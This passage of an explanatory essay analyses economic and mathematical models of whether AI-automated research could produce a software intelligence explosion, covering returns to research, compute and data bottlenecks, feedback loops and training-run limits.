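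Bayesian Investor also argues that σ stops mattering once the remaining weak links are no longer human labour, but accepts that energy, for instance, would still limit growth. σ would then determine how tightly energy limits growth. However, machines can build more power stations, whereas the number of people grows slowly regardless of investment. The argument therefore works if machines can quickly produce the last scarce inputs, but not if those inputs are land, natural resources or political approval.

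Another way round a weak link is to reorganise production so that it needs less of the scarce input or gets more of it. In the earlier example of two equally weighted inputs with a σ of 0.5, if each input is a task done by half the workforce and machines become infinitely good at one of them, output doubles. If the workers from that task then move to the other, it has twice as many workers and output rises to four times its original level. Jones and Tonetti's 18 percent leaves out any such move, so it is too low if office workers can usefully retrain as nurses or electricians. But their simulations let labour move, and growth still accelerates slowly in the scenario based on past automation.

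The scarce input must also be something that people can transfer or economise on. The restaurant with one oven can sell more salads, and a laboratory that is short of chips can choose its experiments more carefully. Each change helps once, and then the owner needs another idea. Critics who add all such gains to Jones and Tonetti's forecasts would count some of them twice, because the model already treats new ways of doing an old task as productivity growth. An example is the move from tilling soil by hand to using an ox and plough, and later a satellite-guided tractor.

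A third reply is that σ rises with time. A company whose machines suddenly become cheaper must at first work with its existing buildings and job descriptions, but it can redesign them over several years. Jones and Tonetti note that σ no longer describes the substitution between machines and people once companies can choose which tasks to automate. In their baseline simulation, machines' share of income settles at about 36 percent, however plentiful the machines become. A σ of 1 produces stable shares, so a σ of 0.3 between tasks is compatible with a value of about 1 between machines and people in the long run. This helps to explain how their second scenario can explode even though people never quite run out of tasks.

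The cap disappears altogether only if long-run σ reaches 1, but it could stop mattering in practice well before that. With two equally weighted inputs and a σ of 0.9, an infinite supply of one would raise output 512-fold. Long-run substitution also takes time, so a faster intelligence explosion can rely on it less. According to Jones, electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. If an AI company's capabilities took off within a few months, its suppliers would have no time to build new chip factories and power stations, and the lower, short-run σ would apply to those inputs.

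## When AI research would speed itself up

So far, the research effort in the equation for idea production has come from the people a company hires and the machines it buys. If AI systems do the research, better algorithms also add to that effort, so each improvement helps produce the next.

In the simplest case, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When algorithmic efficiency, A, doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort, R, doubles too. In the formula for the growth rate, R^λ / A^β, this multiplies the top of the fraction by 2^λ and the bottom by 2^β. Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes a year.

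| β | r | Years taken by the first five doublings | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35, 0.25 | Infinitely many doublings fit into 3.4 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Growth keeps a constant percentage rate |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | Growth slows |

Having AI do the research has the same effect as subtracting λ from β. With β at 0.5, each doubling would take a fixed human staff 1.4 times as long as the one before. Each doubling would take AI researchers 0.71 times as long as the one before, even though ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both cases.

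Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, which means that the returns to research, r, exceed 1. But r alone does not determine the pace. If r is 2 because λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, each doubling takes 84 percent as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings take 6.3 years in total instead of 3.4. Historical data usually determine r much more precisely than λ, so they are a better guide to whether progress would accelerate than to how sharply.

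The simple case also assumes that training efficiency and running efficiency improve at the same rate. If every gain came from making models smaller, training efficiency would rise as the square of running efficiency, because a smaller model also needs less training data. A fourfold gain in A would then only double the number of AI researchers, and r would have to exceed 2 for AI research to speed itself up. Other methods reduce only the compute needed to run a model, so the two kinds of efficiency may still grow at similar rates overall.

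Ord calls this process a labour explosion, because it multiplies researchers without making them more intelligent. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that was more productive.

### Estimates of r for software

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected the evidence on r in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their r is the number of times software doubles each time cumulative effort doubles. "Software" here covers training methods, data, fine-tuning and the programs built around a model. A software intelligence explosion is a runaway acceleration that needs no additional hardware.

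To estimate r, they compared how fast software improved with how fast the number of researchers grew.

| Type of software | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The estimates for chess and vision match those of Erdil and colleagues. The estimate for algorithms in general is the least reliable, and Forethought warns readers to treat it with particular caution. It is the median algorithm's improvement of 28 percent a year divided by the growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7 percent a year.

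Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these studies leave out. Better fine-tuning and faster ways of running a model multiply the gains from better training, and including them might double r. Including new abilities, which efficiency figures do not fully measure, might double it again. These adjustments bring their best guess to between 1 and 4. Davidson had earlier estimated an r of about 7 for computing hardware, though that may be too high.

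Finally, Eth and Davidson lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because researchers made all this progress while their computing power was growing. They conclude that a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely" but that nobody can be confident either way. All three adjustments are judgements, and together they move the estimate by more than most of the measured values differ from 1.

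The speed of a run depends on its initial doubling time as well as on r. Forethought puts the current doubling time of software efficiency at about six months and guesses that full automation might cut it to a month or two. In the next table, the first doubling takes a month and a half, λ is 1 and r stays constant.

| r | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months |
| 1.2 | 9 months |
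| 1 | 15 months |
| 0.8 | 3 years |
| 0.5 | 128 years |

If r is 0.8, progress slows from the first day, yet software would still improve a thousandfold in three years. Whether r is above 1 matters much more in the long run than in the first year. Eth and Davidson likewise expect that even a run that fizzles out could produce roughly a year's worth of progress at today's overall pace, with no new hardware. If r stays above 1, they think software might soon double every few days.

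Fixed hardware imposes some limit at which r must reach zero, so how far a run goes depends on how quickly r falls. Suppose that λ is 1 and β starts at 0.5, so that r starts at 2. If β rises by 0.1 with each doubling, progress peaks at less than three times its starting pace after five doublings. If β rises by only 0.02, progress peaks at about 90 times its starting pace after 25 doublings.

Eth and Davidson doubt that the limit is just above human ability. Humans are simply the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science, and the first AI systems to automate research will probably have used far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up. That suggests there is room for improvement, though it doesn't show how r changes along the way. They also argue that r is more likely to be above 1 if full automation comes soon, because researchers will have used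 up fewer of the easy ideas by then.

### Why the same data support different values

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of A by the growth rate of R, which is valid under steady growth. The growth rate of A is uncertain even for language models. Epoch AI estimated that their training efficiency doubled every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95 percent range of five to fourteen months. If research effort doubled once a year, r would be 2.4 with a five-month doubling time and 0.86 with a fourteen-month one.

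It is harder to decide what counts as effort in the denominator. Imagine a laboratory whose algorithmic efficiency doubles every year, while its staff doubles every two years and its computing power for experiments every eight months. If effort means staff alone, r is 2. Eth and Davidson start by counting researchers and allow for computing power afterwards. Cunningham and colleagues include both from the start, weighting the growth of each by its share of research spending. By their method, if the laboratory spends equally on staff and computing power, effort doubles every year and r is 1. Their own tentative estimate of r is also about 1.

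Reading r in this way rests on three assumptions:

- Growth is steady. If the growth of A is slowing down, the ratio overstates r, which is why it gave 2.4 for the chess program Stockfish when a fuller estimate gave 0.83. If growth is speeding up, the ratio understates r.
- Companies divide their budgets well. A company that gets the most research for its money spends on each input in proportion to what that input contributes. If it misjudges, its spending reflects only its own beliefs about what contributes most.
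- People, AI workers and computing power combine into a single total, which faces the same rising difficulty whatever its make-up. Without this assumption, the record of human research would not show how fast AI researchers would run out of ideas.

Hardware growth may also have made new ideas available. Each larger generation of computers let researchers try methods that had been impossible to test, so they may have been finding the easy ideas at every new scale. With fixed hardware, this supply of easy ideas would stop, and β would be higher than the historical record implies. Eth and Davidson raise this possibility, but answer that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Past data cannot settle the point, because computing power and algorithms improved together in all the records they use for AI.

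The evidence therefore does not clearly show whether r is above or below 1. A value slightly above 1 may be a reasonable guess for research with growing hardware, but an explosion on fixed hardware requires r to stay above 1 after hardware stops growing.

### A condition with three factors

So far, a doubling of A has been assumed to double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues drop that assumption and follow a one percent rise in efficiency around the loop:

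1. Better algorithms raise the capability of the next AI model by c percent for each percent of efficiency.
2. A more capable model raises research effort by e percent for each percent of capability.
3. More effort raises the yearly improvement in A by λ percent for each percent of effort.

Through this route, one percent more efficiency raises the yearly improvement by λ × e × c percent. Efficiency also affects the yearly improvement directly, with an elasticity of 1 − β. Progress accelerates by itself if the two effects together exceed 1:

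(1 − β) + λ × e × c > 1

Moving the 1 − β to the other side leaves λ × e × c > β, and dividing by β gives

r × e × c > 1

AI research speeds itself up only if the product of three quantities exceeds 1: the returns to research, the response of research effort to capability, and the response of capability to algorithms. This form of the condition assumes that β is positive, since otherwise the direct effect could sustain acceleration on its own.

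The threshold of r = 1 applies only if e × c is 1. In the earlier example, algorithms that were ten times as efficient led to four times the research effort, which makes e × c about 0.6. The threshold for r then rises to about 1.7, so Forethought's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision would fall below it.

The value of e depends on how much of the research AI already does. To calculate e, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the value of better AI workers, measured in extra copies of the old ones, by the share of research spending that goes on running them. Suppose one percent more capability is worth one percent more AI workers, and c is 1. If running AI workers takes up a fifth of research spending, e is 0.2 and r must exceed 5. If it takes up four-fifths, r need only exceed 1.25. A laboratory could therefore cross the threshold by handing more of its research to AI, even as ideas get harder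 to find. For the same reason, a weak loop today is limited evidence of how strong the loop would be after full automation.

Efficiency can accelerate without capability accelerating too. If models approach a ceiling, c falls as A rises, and even ever faster gains in efficiency add less and less capability. Cunningham and colleagues add a term for this, but guess that it is close to zero because capability has risen fairly evenly with the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude.

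### Loops through chips, data and revenue

A company with better AI can also earn more money and spend it on chips and data. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three kinds of intelligence explosion by the feedback loops that drive them, and treat the software loop as the classic case. Loops through the wider economy can add to it in two ways:

- Revenue pays for more training compute and data, which make the next model more capable even if algorithms stay the same.
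- Revenue pays for more computing power for experiments and for running AI researchers, which speeds up the improvement of algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues show that, under simple assumptions, the strengths of these loops add to that of the core loop. For example, if the core loop has a strength of 0.6, the loop through training compute and data 0.3, and the loop through research compute 0.2, none could sustain acceleration alone, but together they could, because their strengths sum to 1.1.

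The general rule comes from a 2026 working paper by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, which models the economy as a network of technologies and other stocks that feed one another. Suppose, for example, that there are two stocks, algorithms and chips. A one percent increase in either raises its own yearly improvement by 0.6 percent and the other's by 0.5 percent. If a company had only one of the two, growth would slow down. But if both increase by one percent, the yearly improvement of each rises by 1.1 percent, and growth in both speeds up.

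The general rule uses a table, or matrix, of all these responses. Acceleration requires the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a single number calculated from it, to exceed 1. In the example, it is 1.1. If chips helped to improve algorithms but algorithms did not help to improve chips, it would be 0.6, because gains passed from chips to algorithms would not lead to further gains in chips.

These wider loops change what counts as an outside input. Growth in a company's chips comes from outside the loop when investors fund it in the hope of future profits, but belongs to the loop when revenue from AI pays for it. Cunningham and colleagues consider such effects already evident within AI companies, although they still rely largely on outside investment. The loops also run at different speeds. A new algorithm can go into the next training run, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build, so the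 sum can exceed 1 long before the slower loops contribute much.

The same mathematics applies to a group of companies. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows that laboratories can jointly cross the threshold even when each is below it, provided they learn enough from one another. Measurements inside one company could therefore miss a feedback loop that runs through the whole industry. In one hypothetical scenario, three laboratories that share their advances freely put in 20 percent less effort than three secretive ones, but get from broadly competent AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years instead of 6.1. Burtsev chose the strength of the sharing for illustration, so the scenario shows only that sharing can outweigh effort.

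### Delay and rising difficulty

Burtsev borrows the idea of a reproduction number from the study of epidemics, where it is the number of people whom each infected person infects. For AI, he defines it as

reproduction number = a × χ / σ

Here, a is how much a gain in AI capability could add to research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and integration into the next system, and σ is how fast further progress gets harder. (This σ is unrelated to the elasticity of substitution.) If capability is measured by the logarithm of A, then σ equals β and a × χ equals λ × e × c, so the reproduction number is the same product of three factors that Cunningham and colleagues derive. The fraction χ matters in practice because an AI system that produces excellent research ideas contributes little if people take months to check them.

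Hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress in this model without changing the reproduction number. A laboratory can therefore progress rapidly while each gain contributes less to later progress than the one before. A laboratory that has just crossed the threshold may also look no different from one that is merely growing. Burtsev concludes that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop.

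The model also includes the delay before an improvement leads to better research. In each cycle, a small extra gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number, however much effort a laboratory adds. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the gain can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year. With a reproduction number of 1.05, it can grow at most about 10 percent, which would be hard to detect. Once effort is plentiful, a laboratory can amplify its gains faster only by shortening the cycle or strengthening the feedback.

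In Burtsev's model, rising difficulty eventually stops AI research from speeding itself up. He assumes that σ increases without limit as a research approach nears exhaustion, so the reproduction number must fall below 1 before the approach is exhausted. His scenarios show how much progress can happen first. The baseline scenario, which has no AI feedback, reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across many tasks, after 24 years.

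| Strength of feedback | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 |
| Weak, never self-amplifying | 21 | 53 |
| Moderate, self-amplifying for a while | 13 | 12 |
| Very strong | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These figures follow from Burtsev's assumptions and have little value as forecasts. The moderate case is still instructive. Its reproduction number rises only slightly above 1 and falls back well before AGI, yet that brief episode and the feedback around it bring AGI forward by eleven years. A major discovery could also open up a new approach with its own easy ideas, so progress might come in several bursts with slower periods between them.

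### What infinite growth would require

In the opening table, a β of 0.5 leads to infinite efficiency after 3.4 years. This result assumes that doublings can become arbitrarily short. The twentieth would take only about twelve hours. Ord examines what happens when each trip around the loop takes time.

He calls that time the generation time. It differs from the doubling time because one generation of AI systems may bring several doublings or less than one. If each generation takes a month and brings a larger gain than the last, the doubling time can shrink towards zero while capability stays finite.

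For growth to become infinite by some date, infinitely many generations must occur before then, as in Solomonoff's case. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a journey into infinitely many steps. Ord proves that the only other condition needed is that the total gains grow beyond any limit.

| Time taken by each generation | Gain in each generation | Result |
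|---|---|---|
| Always one month | Capability doubles | Exponential growth |
| Always one month | Capability is multiplied by itself | Faster than exponential, but always finite |
| A half, a third, a quarter of the first, and so on | Any finite gain, however large | Always finite |
| Half as long as the last | Capability rises by 1 | Infinite after two months, if the first takes one |

In the third row, generations become as short as one likes, but infinitely many of them would still take forever, because a half, a third, a quarter and so on add up to an unlimited total. Larger gains per generation cannot make up for generations that shrink this slowly. In the last row, the total time is finite, so even a small fixed gain per generation is enough for unlimited growth in that time.

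Ord's result therefore allows growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Some equations produce such growth even without a minimum generation time. One is dA/dt = A × log A, which could arise if A measures the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as their number grows. Suppose that A starts at 2 and the first doubling takes a year. The next four take 0.58, 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26 years. Ten doublings take about 3.5 years, compared with 3.3 years in the case that reaches infinity after 3.4 years. An observer could hardly tell the two cases apart over a thousandfold improvement, but under this equation a thousand doublings take ten years and A is finite at every date.

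Such cases are rare among equations that treat improvement as continuous, and rising difficulty could easily turn them into slower growth. But if each generation takes a minimum time, they become the normal form of faster-than-exponential growth. Ord's objection is therefore a strong reason not to take the infinite curves literally, but a much weaker reason to expect slow progress, since squaring capability every month would be extraordinarily fast.

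The loops in AI research have very different generation times. Ord's examples range from seconds, for a program that redesigns the instructions and tools around a model, to months for better pretraining and decades for a new way of making chips. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower ones also advance. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient algorithms could shorten each training run, but Ord expects even training times to reach a minimum.

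If they do, and each generation still improves capability by a constant factor, Ord expects progress to pass through four phases. It starts out exponential at the speed of human research, then accelerates as AI shortens each generation. When generations can get no shorter, it settles into a much faster exponential, and it finally levels off as capability approaches a ceiling. The accelerating phase meets the definition of self-sustaining acceleration only while generations keep getting shorter. Ord therefore suggests that regulators might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

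Infinity can also result from the choice of measure. If an AI system stops making mistakes at a kind of task, the average time between its failures becomes infinite, while its reliability only reaches 100 percent. Ord notes that METR's measure of task length could likewise become infinite because a system had mastered the kinds of tasks in the test, even if it still learned more slowly than a person or lacked creativity.

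## Limits from computing power, data and training time

An AI company can run more copies of its AI researchers as long as it has the chips. The copies also need chips to test their ideas, data to train a successor and time for each training run to finish. The estimates of r for software come from years when chips and data both grew quickly, so they are a poor guide to what happens when either stops growing.

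### Why AI research needs experiments

Researchers can rarely calculate in advance how well a change to a training method will work, so they have to train models with and without it and compare the results. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested several well-known improvements to language models one at a time. Multiplying the separate savings suggested that all the changes together would cut the compute needed by a factor of 21.7, but combining them in one model cut it by a factor of only 7.9. The choice of settings can also mislead researchers. For years they considered one common training procedure inherently worse than another for language models, until an experiment with better settings found very little difference.

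Experiments use most of an AI company's research chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that, or 10 percent, on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments in a broad sense, including trial runs at different scales, basic research and producing synthetic training data. The split is approximate, because Epoch AI took the total from press reports and estimated the cost of the final runs itself. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly published models.

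Whether a shortage of computing power or researchers caps research effort depends on the elasticity of substitution between them, σ. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input sets the cap. A large share of spending does not prove that an input is irreplaceable. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers, so a company might buy a lot of it even if more careful thinking could do the same job.

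### Can research labour replace computing power?

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering headcount, wages, the price of renting chips and the compute used for training. They estimated σ from how many more chips per researcher the companies bought as chips became cheaper relative to wages.

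Their first version uses researchers and raw computing power as the two inputs. It gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would mean that either input can easily replace the other.

The second version counts how many experiments a company's chips can run at close to the size of its largest models. If a company has ten times as many chips but also trains models ten times as large, it can run no more of these experiments than before. Measured this way, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on them, as they would if researchers could not replace experiments. The estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

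The two answers have very different consequences for a company whose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips.

| σ | What self-sustaining acceleration requires in Whitfill and Wu's model |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1, with labour and compute equally weighted | r above 2 |
| Below 1 | A negative β, at which even a fixed human staff would make accelerating progress |

Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which calls these findings inconclusive. One reason is that nobody knows whether larger models require larger experiments, so the choice between the two versions is a judgement. Another is that Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024, whereas Epoch AI's estimate implies that it was nine times the compute for final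 runs. If the ratio were wrong by a constant factor, the estimates of σ would not change, but a ratio that shifted over the years could distort both estimates.

The second version is especially vulnerable. It compares companies and years with the same training compute, which under this assumption also have the same research compute, so the estimate depends entirely on differences in headcount. The first version is also vulnerable, since σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently.

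Ho and Whitfill concluded in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025) that the debate rests on shaky data and that experiments are the best way to improve it. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which a company gives research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compares their progress. This would be expensive, though AI workers could replace some of the people. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

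Doubling one input is a weak test, however. With equally weighted inputs, doubling labour raises output by 33 percent if σ is 0.5 and by 46 percent if σ is 2, and a manager who is guessing could hardly tell these apart. With ten times the labour, output would be more than twice as high if σ is 2 as it would be if σ is 0.5. AI workers make such large increases affordable, so they could make the experiment cheaper and more informative.

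Even if σ is below 1, the cap might be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that at one plausible value of σ, about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. That would rule out endless acceleration, but for a time the company could still make decades of progress in a year.

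### Smaller and cheaper experiments

If a laboratory's researchers learn something from only one experiment in ten, choosing experiments perfectly would let them learn ten times as much from the same chips. AI researchers with plenty of time to think might achieve much of that gain quickly, but they could achieve it only once.

Researchers can also run small experiments and extrapolate. If runs at a thousandth of full size predicted the results of full-size runs, the number of useful experiments would rise a thousandfold. Whitfill and Wu include this possibility in their model, but point out that it does not change the conditions for an explosion unless AI researchers keep getting better at extrapolating, beyond what people can do.

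The history of scaling laws suggests that small experiments are useful guides to training larger models, but that their errors grow with scale. OpenAI's 2020 law led researchers to make models too large for the amount of text they were trained on, and DeepMind corrected the balance in 2022. Later studies traced the error partly to the small size of the models behind the 2020 law. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the error would have made little difference at the scales OpenAI had tested, but that correcting it was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute at the budget of a typical notable model in 2023.

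Forethought's point that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs is a more lasting answer. If doubling efficiency doubles both the number of researchers and the number of experiments, research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and the requirement in the table's last row relaxes to an r above 1.

This works for experiments that train a model to a fixed level of capability, but not for those that must be close to the frontier. If a company uses better algorithms to train a better model on the same chips, a full-size test still needs as much compute as before. After ten doublings of efficiency, a test at the old level of capability would use about a thousandth of the compute of a frontier run. Tests at the old level can therefore sustain the loop as long as their results still apply at the new one. The correction of 2022 shows that results can stop applying within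 a few years of scaling, though the harm in that case was modest.

### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Some improvements help large models much more than small ones. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, which process text one piece at a time. The transformer, which processes many pieces at once, then replaced them. When Gundlach and colleagues compared small versions of both, the transformer reached an easy target for prediction error with about an eighth of the LSTM's compute, and a harder target with a twenty-ninth. The savings from refinements made to transformers after 2017 did not grow in this way. Most of these refinements cut compute by less than a factor of two, and together they cut it by less than a factor of ten at any scale tested.

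*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier study, instead judged that improvements whose benefit grows with scale had contributed negligibly. But it relied on published models, whose compute grew over time, so a gain that depended on scale could be mistaken for one that came with time. Gundlach and colleagues could vary the design and the compute separately.

They extrapolated their results to the compute budget of a typical notable model in 2023, which is smaller than that of the leading models, and found a 3,360-fold total gain since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of this gain came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the study as showing efficiency gains of about 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier. The latest version gives 2.1 times a year along the trend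 for notable models and perhaps only a 20-fold gain in a decade at small scale, or about 1.35 times a year.

The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), a tiny fraction of the size of frontier models. The total gain would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold if the difference in how fast the two designs improve with compute varied by 25 percent in either direction.

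If part of the measured progress came from growth in training compute, research on fixed chips would achieve less than the record suggests. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that efficiency and research effort both tripled every year, which gives an r of about 1. If efficiency instead grew by a factor of 1.5 a year, the same calculation gives an r of about 0.4. The lower figure is probably too low, because most of that research effort went into improving large models, but the difference suggests how much the estimate depends on scale.

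Measured progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture of experts, a refinement in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. Measured growth in A can therefore continue for years after researchers have stopped finding anything new.

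Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of this dependence with the formula

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is whichever of A and T is smaller. The usual assumption is C = A × T.

| T | A | Capability if C = A × T | Capability if C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
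| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the third row, algorithms have become ten times as efficient without any effect on capability, because the training runs are too small to benefit. The response of capability to algorithms, c, has fallen from 1 to zero, which breaks the loop regardless of r. In the last row, more compute lets all of those efficiency gains take effect at once. Under this formula, an AI company with fixed chips would stall when A reaches T. Nobody knows how far off that point would be, and real improvements probably lose their value gradually rather than suddenly.

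Another possible explanation for the same evidence is that companies developed algorithms for large training runs because they expected to have ever more compute. They had little reason to look for methods that work best on a fixed budget, and a company without enough compute to run large-scale algorithms could not have tested them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if compute stopped growing, researchers might turn to methods that make better use of the compute they have, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

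The slow progress at small scale does not refute this reading, since few well-resourced researchers were trying to make progress there. But no leading company has yet shown that it can maintain the frontier's rate of progress with constant compute. Proponents of a software-only explosion have to assume that redirected research would succeed where there is the least historical evidence for it.

### Growth spurts

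A simple case shows how quickly a growth spurt can fade. Suppose that training requires two processes, and that overall efficiency, A, depends on the efficiency of each:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

The fractions add because each is the compute that one process uses. If A₁ and A₂ both start at 2, each process uses half a unit of compute and A is 1. The table shows what happens if AI improves only the second process.

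| A₂ | Overall efficiency, A | Gain from the latest doubling of A₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | – |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33 percent |
| 8 | 1.60 | 20 percent |
| 16 | 1.78 | 11 percent |
| 32 | 1.88 | 6 percent |
| Unlimited | 2 | – |

Measurements of the second process alone would show exponential progress, even though the benefit to the whole had nearly disappeared after four doublings. Amdahl's law implies that the spurt lasts longer if AI can improve the process that uses most of the compute.

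Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains where results take little computing power to check, such as making a finished model run faster. New network designs take a lot of computing power to check because their value may appear only in large runs. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the switch from LSTMs to transformers alone accounted for 72 percent of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. AI that excelled at small refinements could therefore produce large early gains but contribute little to new network designs, the kind of change that has mattered most.

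A spurt can restart if people and AI systems start working on the process that now uses most of the compute. In the table, switching becomes worthwhile after one or two doublings. The spurts could follow one another closely if each made AI better at the remaining work, but better AI does not reduce the size of a large test run.

### Data

Training data could be a separate bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's 2025 claim that most algorithmic progress is really data progress. Data progress covers both better filtering of pretraining text and the tasks and examples that companies buy or create for later training. Filtering looks like a one-time gain, since the same bad text can be removed only once. Data for later training may be easier to keep expanding, and AI systems could help produce it.

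For pretraining, the claim appears too strong. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older collections of web text differed in efficiency by less than a factor of three. The creators of a newer collection claimed a factor of ten. Both are small compared with a total gain in the thousands, though better data could interact with scale in ways that nobody has measured well. The claim is more plausible for later stages of training, which these comparisons leave out.

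AI can make its own training data in fields where it can check the answers. In mathematics, for example, a model can write many problems and solutions, and the company can discard those that fail verification. Companies also build learning environments, in which a model tries actions and earns rewards for good results. According to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, and some guesses put data production at around 20 percent of their compute. Synthetic data therefore eases the data shortage partly by using more compute, which is also scarce.

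Tom Davidson of Forethought told Transformer that he expects companies to overcome the problem quickly. A teenager learns to drive in roughly 20 hours, far less than a self-driving car needs, so there must be much more efficient ways to learn. If AI researchers found one, it could carry over between fields, and a small amount of human data might be enough to confirm that it worked.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, disagrees. He argues that even an AI system that learns efficiently cannot learn what no one has recorded. Running a research programme or a chip factory depends on skills that people learn on the job. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, Reed thinks the company would need months of recordings before training could begin, and the first attempt would fail. He expects such delays to lengthen an AI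 takeoff by several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds learning environments for AI developers, reports a shortage of experts to design them.

Both arguments have some merit, but they apply to different kinds of work. Human learning shows that AI could use data far more efficiently, though not how soon anyone will find a way to do it. Reed's objection is strongest for factories and long projects, where feedback comes slowly. Running code shows whether it trains a model faster, so synthetic data could support that part of AI research for longer. Judgement in choosing research directions falls between these cases, because its results may take months to appear.

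### The time a training run takes

Forethought identifies fixed compute for experiments and months-long training runs as the two main obstacles to a software intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms could shorten training runs, but a company cannot use the full gain for both a faster run and a more capable model. If algorithms became four times as efficient, a company could cut a three-month run to about three weeks, or keep it at three months and train a more capable model.

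| How the company uses the gain | Length of the next run | Improvement in the model, as a multiple of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely for capability | 3 months | 4 |
| Split evenly | 6 weeks | 2 |
| Entirely for speed | 3 weeks | 1 |

If every generation brings another fourfold gain and the company always splits it evenly, the training runs take 3 months, 1.5 months, 0.75 months and so on, but never more than six months in total. Retraining would therefore slow the explosion without stopping it, as long as the research kept up. That would be hard, because if efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume for recent progress, a fourfold gain takes about 15 months. By the third generation, AI researchers would have to achieve it in about three weeks.

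Developers have usually prioritized capability. Forethought gives the example of GPT-4, which drew far more interest than GPT-3.5 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of an existing model. A company in a close race might therefore not shorten its training runs.

A company could also shorten training by using more of its chips for each run. OpenAI's final runs used about a tenth of its research compute in 2024. If all its research chips had worked on those runs at once with no loss of efficiency, the runs would have taken about five weeks in total. But experiments would have had to stop during that time, and no company can divide a run perfectly among all its chips, so this method can shorten training only once and by a limited amount.

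Companies can improve an existing model without a full training run by fine-tuning it, giving it better instructions or building better software around it. An analysis that Forethought cites found that a single such innovation often improved performance in a particular domain as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase. These innovations could sustain rapid progress between training runs, perhaps for months. How much longer that progress could last depends on how much unused ability the underlying model has.

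### Buying more chips

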